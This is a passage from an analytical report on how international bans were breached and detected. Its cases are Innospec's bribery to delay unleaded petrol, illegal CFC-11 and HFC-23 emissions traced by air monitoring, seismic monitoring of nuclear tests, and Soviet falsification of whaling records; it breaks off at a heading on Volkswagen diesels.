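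The remaining countries took another 15 years. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped selling leaded petrol by 2016. Algeria's state oil company stopped making it in September 2020 and spent ten months cleaning storage tanks and distribution networks. In July 2021 the government confirmed that filling stations no longer sold it, though this doesn't rule out illegal sales. Ghana's environment minister praised the campaign and said it had exposed "illegalities", but did not explain what they were.

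### Innospec's bribes

Innospec, formerly called Octel, made tetraethyl lead in Britain and was losing its customers one country at a time. The US Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations* calls it the world's only manufacturer. This may be an exaggeration, since British prosecutors mentioned an agent marketing a Chinese supply to Indonesia. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), Innospec paid about $6.3 million in bribes between 2000 and 2007 and promised another $2.9 million. The contracts it won in return brought in $177 million, including $60 million in profit. The company settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations, but pleaded guilty to criminal charges over much of the same conduct.

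Innospec first exploited the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions and buy civilian goods. The company inflated its prices by about 10% and paid or promised the difference to the Iraqi government. After the programme ended in 2003, it bribed oil ministry officials to keep ordering, and paid for a seven-day honeymoon. In 2005 its agent wrote, "We are sharing most of our profits with Iraqi officials." The next year Innospec paid $150,000 to make sure that MMT, a competing additive, failed its field test, so that it would not be approved.

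Indonesia was planning to switch to unleaded petrol when Innospec spent about $2.9 million on bribes there. *The Pertamina Bribery Case* (Movanet, 2010) reproduces parts of the British prosecutors' case. Internally, Innospec called some of the money the "Lead Defense" fund and named another fund after the government's director general of oil and gas. In January 2005 the state oil company, Pertamina, ordered 446 tonnes of the lead additive, and Innospec agreed to provide $300,000 for a senior Pertamina official. It hid part of this payment by raising its agent's commission from 6% to 10%, and the rest by using a false invoice. The bribery lasted until 2005, when Indonesia no longer needed the additive, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse.

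A British judge who sentenced four Innospec executives in 2014 called the delay of unleaded petrol in Indonesia a direct consequence of the company's actions. His remarks, which Vitou and Kovalevsky (2014) published in *Supersize me*, do not give the length of the delay, and he accepted that Indonesia could not have switched overnight. The effect of Innospec's bribes in Iraq is less clear. Sellers of MMT, a rival additive, sued Innospec for the business they said they had lost. Subject to Inquiry's *Civil damages claims begin in the UK following a corruption prosecution* (2014) explains that they first had to prove that Iraq had decided in late 2003 to replace the lead additive with MMT. They failed to prove this or either of the other two points they needed (Out-Law, 2014), so Iraq might have kept buying the lead additive even without the bribes.

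Innospec pleaded guilty in both countries in March 2010 and agreed to pay $40.2 million, including $2.2 million for unrelated dealings with Cuba. Prosecutors thought the penalties could have exceeded $400 million in the United States and $150 million in Britain, but reduced them because the company could not pay. FCPA Professor's *Lord Justice Thomas's Innospec Sentencing Remarks* (2010) quotes the British judge, who considered his country's $12.7 million share "wholly inadequate". The investigation had cost Innospec at least another $32 million. Subtracting this and the $38 million for bribery from a $60 million profit leaves a loss of about $10 million. By the calculation used for secret breaches, this loss would deter bribery only if the chance of detection were above about 86%. With penalties of $550 million, a chance of about 10% would have been enough. The $60 million overstates the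 gain from bribery if Innospec could have won some of the contracts honestly.

The executives faced heavier penalties. The Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd* lists prison terms of three years, after an appeal, for the former chief executive Dennis Kerrison, two years for his successor Paul Jennings and 18 months for the scientist Miltiades Papachristos. David Turner, who ran the business and testified against two colleagues, received a suspended sentence. Indonesian courts later imprisoned a Pertamina director for five years and the owner of Innospec's local agency for three.

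### Delay without a breach

Innospec hid the bribes but sold the additive openly to state refineries in countries that still allowed it, so it did not secretly breach a ban on leaded petrol. Britain had banned leaded petrol in 2000, but a British company could still supply the additive to other countries, much as Swedish factories had once made matches that Swedes could not buy. A count of breaches would therefore include none for leaded petrol, even though corruption kept some Indonesians breathing lead for longer.

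The substitute still explains much of that record. Once a refinery could make unleaded petrol, it had little reason to buy the additive in secret, so Innospec's best chance was to corrupt the decision before the ban came into force. The judge in 2014 said that the company wanted to keep selling a very profitable product and to gain time to develop an alternative. Bryant & May and Diamond already had alternatives. Makers of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, were in a similar position once they could sell replacements. Some proposals for AI would likewise let companies keep chips that run models but can't train them.

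The substitute doesn't fully explain compliance with the match bans. The United States had only 16 match factories to watch, the evidence was on sale in every shop, and a manufacturer who cheated could lose the whole factory. Denmark maintained its ban for more than 20 years without the sesquisulfide match, but its seven factories employed only 256 people, so it was giving up little. Many other governments waited to impose a ban until the new match meant that they, too, would give up little. The substitute therefore reduced the temptation to cheat but also helped determine which governments agreed to a ban at all, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues describe.

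## Breaches measured from a distance: ozone-destroying gases and nuclear tests

Governments banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes, as most match companies had done, but CFC-11 was still cheaper than its legal alternatives, and years after the ban some manufacturers were secretly making it again. Scientists discovered this by measuring the air on islands hundreds of kilometres away. Remote measurement has also been the main way of checking bans on nuclear tests. Gases and the seismic waves from nuclear tests cross borders, so other countries can detect them without the violator's permission, whereas inspectors have to visit the site.

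### A ban that relied on governments' own reports

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out gases that destroy ozone, and they had to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used CFC-11 as a refrigerant and to make the bubbles in polyurethane foam, which insulates buildings and refrigerators. China, which signed the protocol in 1991, has the largest market for this foam, with about 40% of global consumption, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019).

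Each party reports its own production to the protocol's secretariat every year. The protocol created no international inspectorate to look for undeclared factories, and a government that does not know about an illegal factory will report zero in good faith. In 2010, old foam still held a large stock of CFC-11, known as the bank, which leaks out over decades. Emissions were therefore not expected to stop that year, but they should have fallen steadily as the bank emptied.

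### From air samples to two provinces

Two networks monitor CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs one, and an international group of scientists runs the other, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). Far from any factory, the gas is well mixed, so a few stations are enough to estimate how much of it the whole atmosphere contains. Scientists can then work out the emissions:

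emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed.

Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2% of the world's CFC-11 each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by 0.8% a year, so leaks from the bank were replacing more than half of what sunlight destroyed. From 2014 to 2018 it fell by only 0.5% a year. The air held roughly 5 million tonnes, so the difference of 0.3% implies that emissions rose by about 15,000 tonnes a year. A more careful calculation in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review for the protocol's parties, put the increase at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

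The slower fall did not prove that anyone was making CFC-11, because winds might have been carrying less of the gas to the upper atmosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Stephen Montzka, the NOAA scientist who led the discovery, was already discussing this possibility at conferences in 2016. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew as the decline slowed, which pointed to new emissions in the north. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so new emissions raise the concentration first in the hemisphere where they occur.

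To locate the source more precisely, scientists needed stations near enough to catch plumes of pollution before they mixed with the rest of the air. Two stations downwind of China took frequent measurements, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Suppose air rich in CFC-11 reaches Gosan on Monday, and weather records show that it passed over Shandong. On Tuesday the air comes from South Korea and contains no extra CFC-11. One pair of readings proves little, but after several years of them a computer can search for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the peaks in CFC-11.

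Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used four models and found that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The standard deviation was 3,000 tonnes, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the true increase has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 4,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and the chance that there was no increase is about 1%. They saw no significant increase in any other region where they had suitable data.

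Eastern China's share of the global rise is much less certain. Chipperfield and colleagues put it at 60 ± 40%, a wide range because both the regional and the global increases are uncertain. Eastern China may have caused the whole rise or only a fifth of it, and any remainder could have come from anywhere without a station nearby.

The gas could also have escaped from old foam as people demolished buildings and scrapped refrigerators. Rigby told Caixin that his team had considered this, but earlier forecasts of emissions from demolition had predicted a smaller rise for the whole world over 20 years than the team measured in eastern China over four or five. A rise in carbon tetrachloride emissions also fits well with new production. Factories make CFC-11 from this chemical, and some of it escapes, whereas old foam would not have released it. Eastern China's emissions of it rose from about 6,000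 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017. This evidence would be weak alone, because carbon tetrachloride has other industrial sources.

### What foam makers admitted and what China disputed

The models could locate the emissions only to the level of a province. After Montzka's team published the global increase in May 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the companies responsible. It contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and raw-material suppliers through online trading sites. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. Employees at a factory in Hebei said they received tips about government inspections and hid the materials. Later in 2018, EIA published tests of foam from three Chinese companies, and every sample contained CFC-11.

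EIA did not choose the companies at random, so its 86% figure can't be applied to the whole industry. Chinese government inspectors searched 1,172 businesses in August 2018 and found CFC-11 at only 10, less than 1%. The true share was probably somewhere in between, since the inspectors included companies that EIA had no reason to contact, and some businesses may have known the inspectors were coming.

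China's environment ministry accepted that underground factories existed. It had counted 14 cases of illegal production between 2010 and mid-2018, and its inspectors seized another 130 tonnes of CFC-11 in August 2018. But it denied that illegal production was large enough to explain the measurements. Its spokesman said in May 2019 that earlier investigations had found no large-scale use. Yao Bo, a government scientist, told Caixin that there were too few stations and that the estimates could be off by nearly 50%. Rigby and colleagues had stated a similar uncertainty, and even half of 7,000 tonnes a year would have been a serious breach.

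Hu Jianxin of Peking University had a better objection. Foam releases CFC-11 slowly. By Caixin's account, a tenth of the gas escapes at first, so emissions of 7,000 tonnes would require producing about 70,000 tonnes. China's annual quota for the main legal substitute was only about 60,000 tonnes, and Hu asked who could be buying so much CFC-11. But the production estimate depends heavily on how much gas escapes early. If a quarter escapes while workers make the gas and blow the foam, producing 28,000 tonnes would be enough. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the stock of CFC-11 in eastern China grew by at most 112,000 tonnes between 2013 and 2018, or about 20,000 tonnes a year, which also implies a much smaller industry than Hu calculated. Hu later advised on their review, and Yao co-wrote it.

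Some local officials in China had direct evidence of illegal CFC-11 production years before the scientists published anything, but that evidence did not alert the protocol's other parties. In 2015 the authorities found that a single company in Shandong had made 1,102 tonnes of the gas between November 2011 and October 2012. In 2017 a compliance official in the same province wrote in a Chinese trade journal that many local businesses had illegally bought or used CFC-11 because it was cheap and they ran little risk of punishment.

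Private companies seem to have committed the breach, in violation of Chinese law, and none of this evidence shows that the central government organised or approved it. China's declarations were still wrong, and other parties could not have corrected them from the declarations alone.

### A long detection lag and a quick fall

Emissions began to rise in 2013, and the public learned of it about five years later, in 2018. Scientists needed several years of data to be sure the rise was real. An increase of 13,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 5,000 is hard to dismiss, but a breach half as large would have been much easier to mistake for a fluctuation. The global networks could never have detected the Shandong company by itself. Because atmospheric measurements show an industry's combined emissions, they may deter a government that has to answer for the total, but the owner of a small factory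 can assume that his share will make no difference.

By 2019 annual global emissions of CFC-11 had fallen by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, to their 2008–2012 level. Annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 average. China had dismantled illegal plants and punished companies that used the gas, and publicity probably encouraged it to act. But eastern China's emissions of two related gases began to fall before the discovery became public, CFC-12 (which factories often make together with CFC-11) around 2016 and carbon tetrachloride around 2017. CFC-11 production may therefore already have been declining, perhaps because of local enforcement, so publicity should not get all the credit for ending it.

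Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the breach added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of emissions by 2019. They get the lower figure by assuming that emissions would otherwise have followed their 2002–2012 trend, and the higher one by comparing emissions with the considerably smaller amount that engineers expected to leak from the bank. The excess will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by up to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. CFC-11 in foam made during those years will continue to leak and cause further damage.

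### HFC-23 and the meaning of "practicable"

Nobody was allowed to make CFC-11, so proof of new production was enough to establish a breach. The rule on another gas, HFC-23, is much less clear. HFC-23 does not destroy ozone, but one kilogram warms the climate as much as 14,700 kilograms of carbon dioxide. It forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, an ingredient of Teflon and other plastics. Under the Kigali Amendment, which governments added to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, parties must destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable". The obligation began in 2020, or on ratification for parties that ratified later, and by the end of 2023 it applied to every country that reported making HCFC-22.

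Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, calculated from AGAGE's measurements that the world emitted 14,200 ± 700 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023. Governments' reports implied only about 2,000 tonnes, a gap of 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. The gap was about 15,000 tonnes in 2019 and hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. After Montzka and colleagues added all the other known sources, including Teflon factories, semiconductor factories and chemical reactions in the air (less than 220 tonnes a year), 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes remained unexplained.

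Measurements and reports of HFC-23 emissions had agreed well for 20 years, with an average difference of only 700 tonnes a year between 1995 and 2014. During part of that time, a UN climate programme paid factories in China and other developing countries to destroy HFC-23 and verified that they did. A gap opened in 2015. The destruction reported by developing countries grew by more than 15,000 tonnes a year, but measured emissions were 4,000 tonnes higher in 2023 than in 2014. Factories may well have destroyed less than they claimed once they no longer had to satisfy the programme. Montzka and colleagues also consider it possible that emissions grew from an unidentified or underestimated source. They think factories did destroy a lot of HFC-23, because the gap has been smaller than the reported destruction.

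Their estimates for individual regions show how much of the world is still unmonitored.

| Area | Measured emissions in 2023 (tonnes) | Reported emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900 for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | under 10 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | under 10 for all of Japan |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20, for 2022 |
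| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia, United States | no estimate | about 50 |

The reports do not all cover the same sources. The United States and Russia, for example, reported about 1,000 tonnes to the UN's climate body for 2022 because they included all uses. But the gap between emissions and reports for eastern China is far too large to explain this way, and makes up about 40% of the global gap. South Korea and north-western Europe also emitted several times what they reported, though the amounts were small.

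The regional estimates add up to 6,100 tonnes, so some 8,000 tonnes came from places scientists could not identify. The five countries in the last row probably don't account for all of it, because they reported generating only about 7% of the world's HFC-23, or roughly 1,700 tonnes, before any destruction. Even if they had released all of that, more than 6,000 tonnes would be unexplained. The rest could have come from parts of China that the Gosan station can't observe, from factories that produce more than they report, or from an unknown process. Clare Perry of EIA also suspects illegal HCFC-22 plants, which would be unlikely to burn their waste gas.

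More stations would help settle this, but they take years to set up and need the host country's cooperation. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh* (2025) describes an expert group's plan for three stations in poorly covered regions. Local staff would collect air in flasks for about six months to test each site, then for another two years before long-term monitoring began. The European Union has offered €4.5 million for the work. Existing stations may also lose funding. NASA helps pay for five of AGAGE's 16 stations, and in May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to halve the budget of the NASA division responsible, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*.

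Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether anyone had broken the rule, because the parties have never defined "practicable". Megumi Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, told Inside Climate News that if a party reports destroying some HFC-23 at each facility, her office understands that the party has done what is practicable. The secretariat takes the reported amounts at "face value" and had no cases of non-compliance under investigation. Avipsa Mahapatra of EIA argues that "practicable" means whatever is technically feasible. Incinerators can destroy at least 99% of the gas, and the fund that helps developing countries comply assumes that emissions can be kept to 0.1% of HCFC-22 production. In 2023, measured emissions were 1.1% of production. US regulations limit emissions to the same 0.1%, and the country's environment agency says every plant complied in 2023, but no atmospheric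 estimate exists to confirm this.

A factory saves little by releasing the gas. Running an incinerator costs $5 to $9 per kilogram of HFC-23 destroyed, according to Chinese government figures. If the whole gap consisted of gas that factories should have burned, they would have saved only about $60 million to $110 million in 2023, a small sum for a global industry. But the Kigali Amendment sets no penalty for releasing the gas, and as of May 2025 China had neither enforced an emissions limit nor introduced penalties, so even a small saving can make releasing it worthwhile.

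The parties have responded mostly with requests for information. At the parties' 2024 meeting, the United States and Canada proposed that countries whose measured and reported emissions differed substantially act to reduce the difference. China replied that more research was needed. In the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XXXVI/3*, the parties noted the excess "with concern" and invited governments to explain how they calculated their emissions. Five replied: China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States. A year later, in *Decision XXXVII/2*, the parties asked for another analysis of the gap and invited the remaining producers to explain their methods by February 2026, "on a voluntary basis". They also invited governments to examine their own sources and report anything new.

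KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the discrepancy was still a concern when the parties met again in November 2026. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports that the parties agreed at that meeting on $695 million for the protocol's fund for developing countries in 2027–2029. The figure for the previous three years was $965 million. The parties had earlier asked the fund's managers to consider paying for trial monitoring stations.

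### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

Countries that wanted to ban nuclear tests also needed a way to detect them and identify who had carried them out. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive particles that winds carry around the world, and one under water makes a sound that crosses oceans. Rock may trap almost all the radioactivity from an underground explosion, so other countries have to depend on seismometers, which also record earthquakes.

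Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others. Many earthquakes also begin deeper than anyone can drill. These differences are clear when the event is large, but a weak event reaches only a few stations, and vibrations from traffic, wind and ocean waves obscure the signal. Seismic monitoring therefore has two thresholds. Stations can detect an event above the lower one, but seismologists can confidently identify it only above the higher one.

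In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. On-site inspections could have shown whether an ambiguous tremor was an explosion. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and that inspections created opportunities for espionage. The espionage risk is an example of the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

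An invented example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections could have mattered. Suppose that seismometers record ten doubtful tremors in a year and that one is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site they visit, three inspections have a 30% chance of finding the test and seven have a 70% chance. With the prize of 100 and penalty of 50 used earlier, the chance of detection must be above 67% to deter a cheat, so seven inspections would be enough and three would not.

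| Doubtful tremors in a year | Chance that 3 inspections find the test | Chance that 7 inspections find the test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 50 | 6% | 14% |

The number of doubtful tremors matters even more than the number of inspections. If better seismometers had reduced the doubtful tremors from ten to four, Khrushchev's offer would have been sufficient. With 50 doubtful tremors, even the American demand would have achieved little. Both governments chose their inspection numbers without a technical calculation, and Daley describes the choices as political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

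The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later in 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Each side gave up only the kinds of test the other could detect from outside, and both continued testing underground for decades. Compliance with the treaty is therefore partly the result of its exemption for underground tests.

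Opponents of a wider ban also argued that a cheat could muffle an underground explosion to weaken its signal. According to Daley, the effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the geology, the construction work and the other traces cheating would leave. Opponents made the assumptions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and the consequences for a state that was caught. Seismologists could narrow the range of reasonable estimates, but they could not decide how much risk a government should accept.

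### The network for a complete ban

An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods before governments agreed on a complete ban. Negotiators then built the group's ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996. The instruments in the treaty's monitoring network can make up for one another's weaknesses. Seismometers locate an underground event within hours but may not reveal its cause. Radioactive gases that seep out of the rock can prove that the explosion was nuclear, though they may take weeks to escape, and sometimes none do. When a station detects these gases, analysts use weather models to trace where the air came from, much as Rigby and colleagues did with CFC-11.

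The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. This is good evidence that the instruments work, but weaker evidence that they would catch a secret breach, because North Korea announced its tests and had not signed the treaty. A state that wanted to hide a test would probably choose a much smaller explosion. The organisation that runs the network says it can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Below that, detection depends more on where the explosion is and how close the nearest stations are.

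In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection. China denied this. The CTBT organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. It later added that one station had recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, but that they were too weak for it to determine the cause with confidence.

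The American claim is a rival's accusation, and there is little public evidence for it. But the network's failure to detect a test does not refute the claim, because the alleged explosion was below the network's detection threshold. The suggestion that the explosion was muffled makes the claim even harder to disprove. Even if the claim is true, China did not violate a treaty in force, because the CTBT takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and China and the United States are among those that have signed but not ratified. By signing, however, China took on an obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it had also declared that it would not test. China has no obligation to admit inspectors until the treaty is in force, when parties will be able to request an on-site inspection if they suspect a test.

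## False records and rigged tests: Soviet whaling and Volkswagen diesels

Factory owners in Shandong could not alter the air samples that scientists took on Jeju, but Soviet whalers and Volkswagen's engineers produced the evidence by which others judged them. The Soviet Union falsified its catch reports for decades, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust fully only during official tests.

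The whaling rules limited how many whales fleets could kill each season, and where and when they could hunt, but did not ban industrial whaling. They prohibited any killing of a few species, and Soviet fleets secretly killed thousands of those whales too.

### Inspectors on the whalers' payroll

Fifteen nations, including the Soviet Union, signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set catch limits, seasons and minimum lengths, and prohibited killing calves and nursing mothers. The rules fully protected right whales and bowheads from the start, and southern humpbacks from 1963.

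Each country reported the species, sex, length and location of its catch to a statistical bureau, just as governments report their own CFC production. Every whaling fleet had to carry a national inspector on its factory ship, the large vessel that processed the whales. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how this worked in practice, based on formerly secret reports and interviews with whalers and biologists. The Soviet ministry that ran the fleets appointed and paid the inspectors. An inspector spent seven or eight months at sea with a crew whose bonuses depended on the catch. One team of inspectors wrote in 1967 that its main task was to help fulfil the production plan and to reduce violations, although the fleet could not do both.

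### Two sets of records

When a crew hauled a whale on deck, biologists measured it and recorded the true details in a journal and on an individual card, the "whale passport". Every day or week, the inspector and an official called the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" the data. They deleted protected whales or replaced them with legal species, such as fin or sei whales. If a whale was slightly under the legal length, they sometimes added half a metre or a metre to its record. Because the ministry used length to calculate the weight of the catch, and so the fleet's output, they sometimes reduced the recorded lengths of larger whales to compensate. They left in a few violations to make the data more believable. Officials in Moscow then combined the fleets' figures, probably to keep the total within the Soviet quota, and sent them to the bureau.

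The state kept the true figures secret but needed them for research and administration. This later allowed historians to compare them with the official reports, as Ivashchenko and Clapham did in *Too Much Is Never Enough*.

| Soviet catch | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Antarctic sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Antarctic minke whales | 17,079 | 49,905 |
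| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All Antarctic whales, 1946–86 | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All North Pacific whales, 1948–79 | 169,615 | 194,177 |

The two totals differ by about 177,000 whales, usually rounded to 180,000. The difference understates the deception, because the invented fin and sei whales offset some of the unreported ones. The Soviets left out about 190,000 whales of the species they under-reported in each ocean, and invented another 13,000. Neither figure includes whales reported with a false length or sex. On the factory ship *Dalniy Vostok*, inspectors found that 4,391 of the 6,006 kills in 1966, or 73%, broke the rules.

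These numbers come from the violator's own archives, which are the strongest kind of evidence, but even the secret files contain false entries. In 1968 the scientists and the inspector with one fleet both recorded 133 bowhead whales, but the fleet's production report listed none and gave higher numbers of fin and sei whales instead. True sperm whale data are also missing for three North Pacific seasons, so the total there includes an estimate of 4,000.

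The false reports also led the IWC to make a harmful rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reporting most of them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It therefore lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females, which were already more depleted than the males.

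### Targets, bonuses and fines

Soviet planners set production targets for each fleet with little regard for how many whales were left. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting a target and 60% for exceeding it by a fifth. The next year's target was often the previous year's catch, so a crew that did well then had to catch at least as many whales from a smaller population. Under that rule, a fleet that started with a target of 1,000 whales and beat each year's target by 10% would have a target of about 1,600 after five years.

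In August 1967 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet missed its monthly target. In September it found a group of right whales off Sakhalin, in the Sea of Okhotsk, and killed 126 of them. It exceeded that month's target for total output by 69%. The inspectors wrote that the fleet would have missed its target for the year if it had strictly followed the regulations. They fined the whalers for only one of the 132 right whales killed that season.

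Some inspectors did try to stop the illegal whaling. In 1968 one cabled Moscow that his fleet was hunting protected bowheads, but the ministry took two weeks to order the captain to stop. The inspector's report listed 869 illegal whales and 91 fines totalling 1,540 roubles, shared among 21 people, or about 73 roubles each. The average whaler on one fleet earned 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses, so a 25% bonus for a full year would have been worth 900 roubles, enough to make cheating profitable even for a whaler who was certain to be fined.

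The gain to the Soviet state is harder to establish. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* argues that the slaughter had none of the economic logic of poaching or illegal logging. An earlier history of whaling calculated that Soviet whale oil cost 2.4 times as much to produce as to buy. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject this figure because it relies on the false catch reports and on Western European prices. Soviet internal reports suggest that the large new fleets made a profit until the end of the 1960s, but the state set its own prices, so this profit doesn't show that the whaling was worth its cost. Much of the catch was wasted. Crews often stripped off the blubber and dumped the rest. They also measured some rotten whales, which still counted towards output, and then threw them overboard whole.

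### Why suspicion led nowhere

Other whaling nations had plenty of clues. In 1959–61 two Soviet fleets killed almost 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic, and the population off eastern Australia and Oceania collapsed so quickly that whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand closed. Scientists had also shot numbered metal tags into living whales, for whalers to return after a kill. Soviet fleets returned two tags that had been shot into humpbacks but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. The Soviet Union had also increased its Antarctic fleets from two to four while agreeing to take only 20% of the total catch, which two fleets could easily have done. In the 1962–63 season it actually took 34%.

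The Soviet statistics also looked wrong. In the early 1960s, the IWC asked three independent scientists to assess Antarctic whale populations. In other countries' data, the average length of whales and the number caught for a given effort were falling steadily, as expected when whales become scarce. The Soviet data showed no such pattern. Sidney Holt, one of the three, recalled that a Soviet fleet captain advised them not to waste too much time on the figures. The scientists left most of the Soviet data out of their analysis, which protected their estimates from false numbers but did not expose the fraud.

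Nobody formally accused the Soviet Union at the IWC. Norwegian whalers and officials discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960, but feared that the Soviet Union would leave the convention if they raised it. A country could report its own violations to the commission but had no procedure for reporting another's. Most of those who suspected cheating also did not know its scale. The scientists who found the CFC-11 breach were in a stronger position because they could publish an estimate in tonnes without anyone's permission.

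### Seventeen years without foreign observers

Norway proposed putting foreign observers on factory ships in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union had good reason to resist. According to a secret report from 1961, 60% of its Antarctic catch broke the rules. The report predicted that humpbacks would disappear from the catch entirely if observers came.

Soviet delegates usually delayed the observer scheme rather than rejecting it outright. When Norway and the Netherlands temporarily left the convention, the delegates said that observers would be useless until every whaling country was a member. Once both countries had returned, the delegates wanted to wait until governments had ratified an agreement on national quotas. They then asked to renegotiate the quotas, and at one point they insisted that observers on Soviet ships come from communist countries. Other governments, notably Japan's, also contributed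 to the delay. An agreement on observers expired in 1966 before it came into operation, and its replacement began only in 1972. In the last season before the new scheme started, the Soviet Antarctic fleets killed more than twice their quota of the large baleen whales, plus 11,221 sperm whales.

The observers ended the largest violations, but crews kept cheating. Japan and the Soviet Union supplied observers for each other's fleets. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat and had little interest in reducing the supply. Some Japanese observers knew about the illegal catches and ignored them. Crews distracted others, for example by inviting them to an officer's cabin for food and vodka. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* explains that catcher boats radioed ahead when they had an illegal whale, and the factory crew needed to keep the observer away for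 only about half an hour. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. Crews also recorded three small minke whales as two larger ones, and called the unrecorded animal a "green whale".

Ivashchenko and colleagues say that deception and complicity together subverted the scheme. That fairly describes the ships they studied, but the worst excesses did stop when observers arrived. By then whales were also scarce and some of the factory ships were old, so the observers were not the only reason. A scheme with observers from a country that bought no whale meat would have better tested what observers can achieve.

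### The biologists who kept the data

The rules required scientists to destroy the whale passports a few months after each voyage, once they had written their reports. Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist who had also worked as an inspector, thought this was an unacceptable waste of data. He secretly kept more than 57,000 passports, which covered 15 years of whaling by one fleet. Other biologists saved copies of reports.

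They could not safely publish any of this while the Soviet Union existed, because revealing it was a crime. KCAW's *The Secret History of Soviet Whaling* (2014) recounts a conversation that helped start the disclosure. The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov offered an American colleague, Robert Brownell, more data on right whales. Brownell asked whether he meant five, ten or fifteen animals, and Yablokov replied that he had "a few hundred". Officially, the Soviet Union had caught only 15 right whales in all its years of whaling in the Antarctic and North Pacific.

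In November 1993 Yablokov, by then an adviser to President Yeltsin, described the illegal whaling to a conference of marine mammal scientists. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the biologist Berzin, the editors put the audience at 1,500 and call the speech a national confession. They also say that people who had led the illegal whaling destroyed many of the remaining records to prevent their release.

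The illegal whaling began in 1948 and came to light 45 years later, in 1993, six years after Soviet whaling had ended. The cheating under the observer scheme was not revealed until 2009. Insiders' disclosures therefore gave historians an unusually complete account but came too late to protect the whales. Many people knew the secret, because everyone who worked on a factory deck could see which species came aboard. It lasted because the state controlled publication and punished disclosure, and because crews went ashore in foreign ports only in small groups, each led by a Communist Party member or an officer.

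### A car that detected its own test

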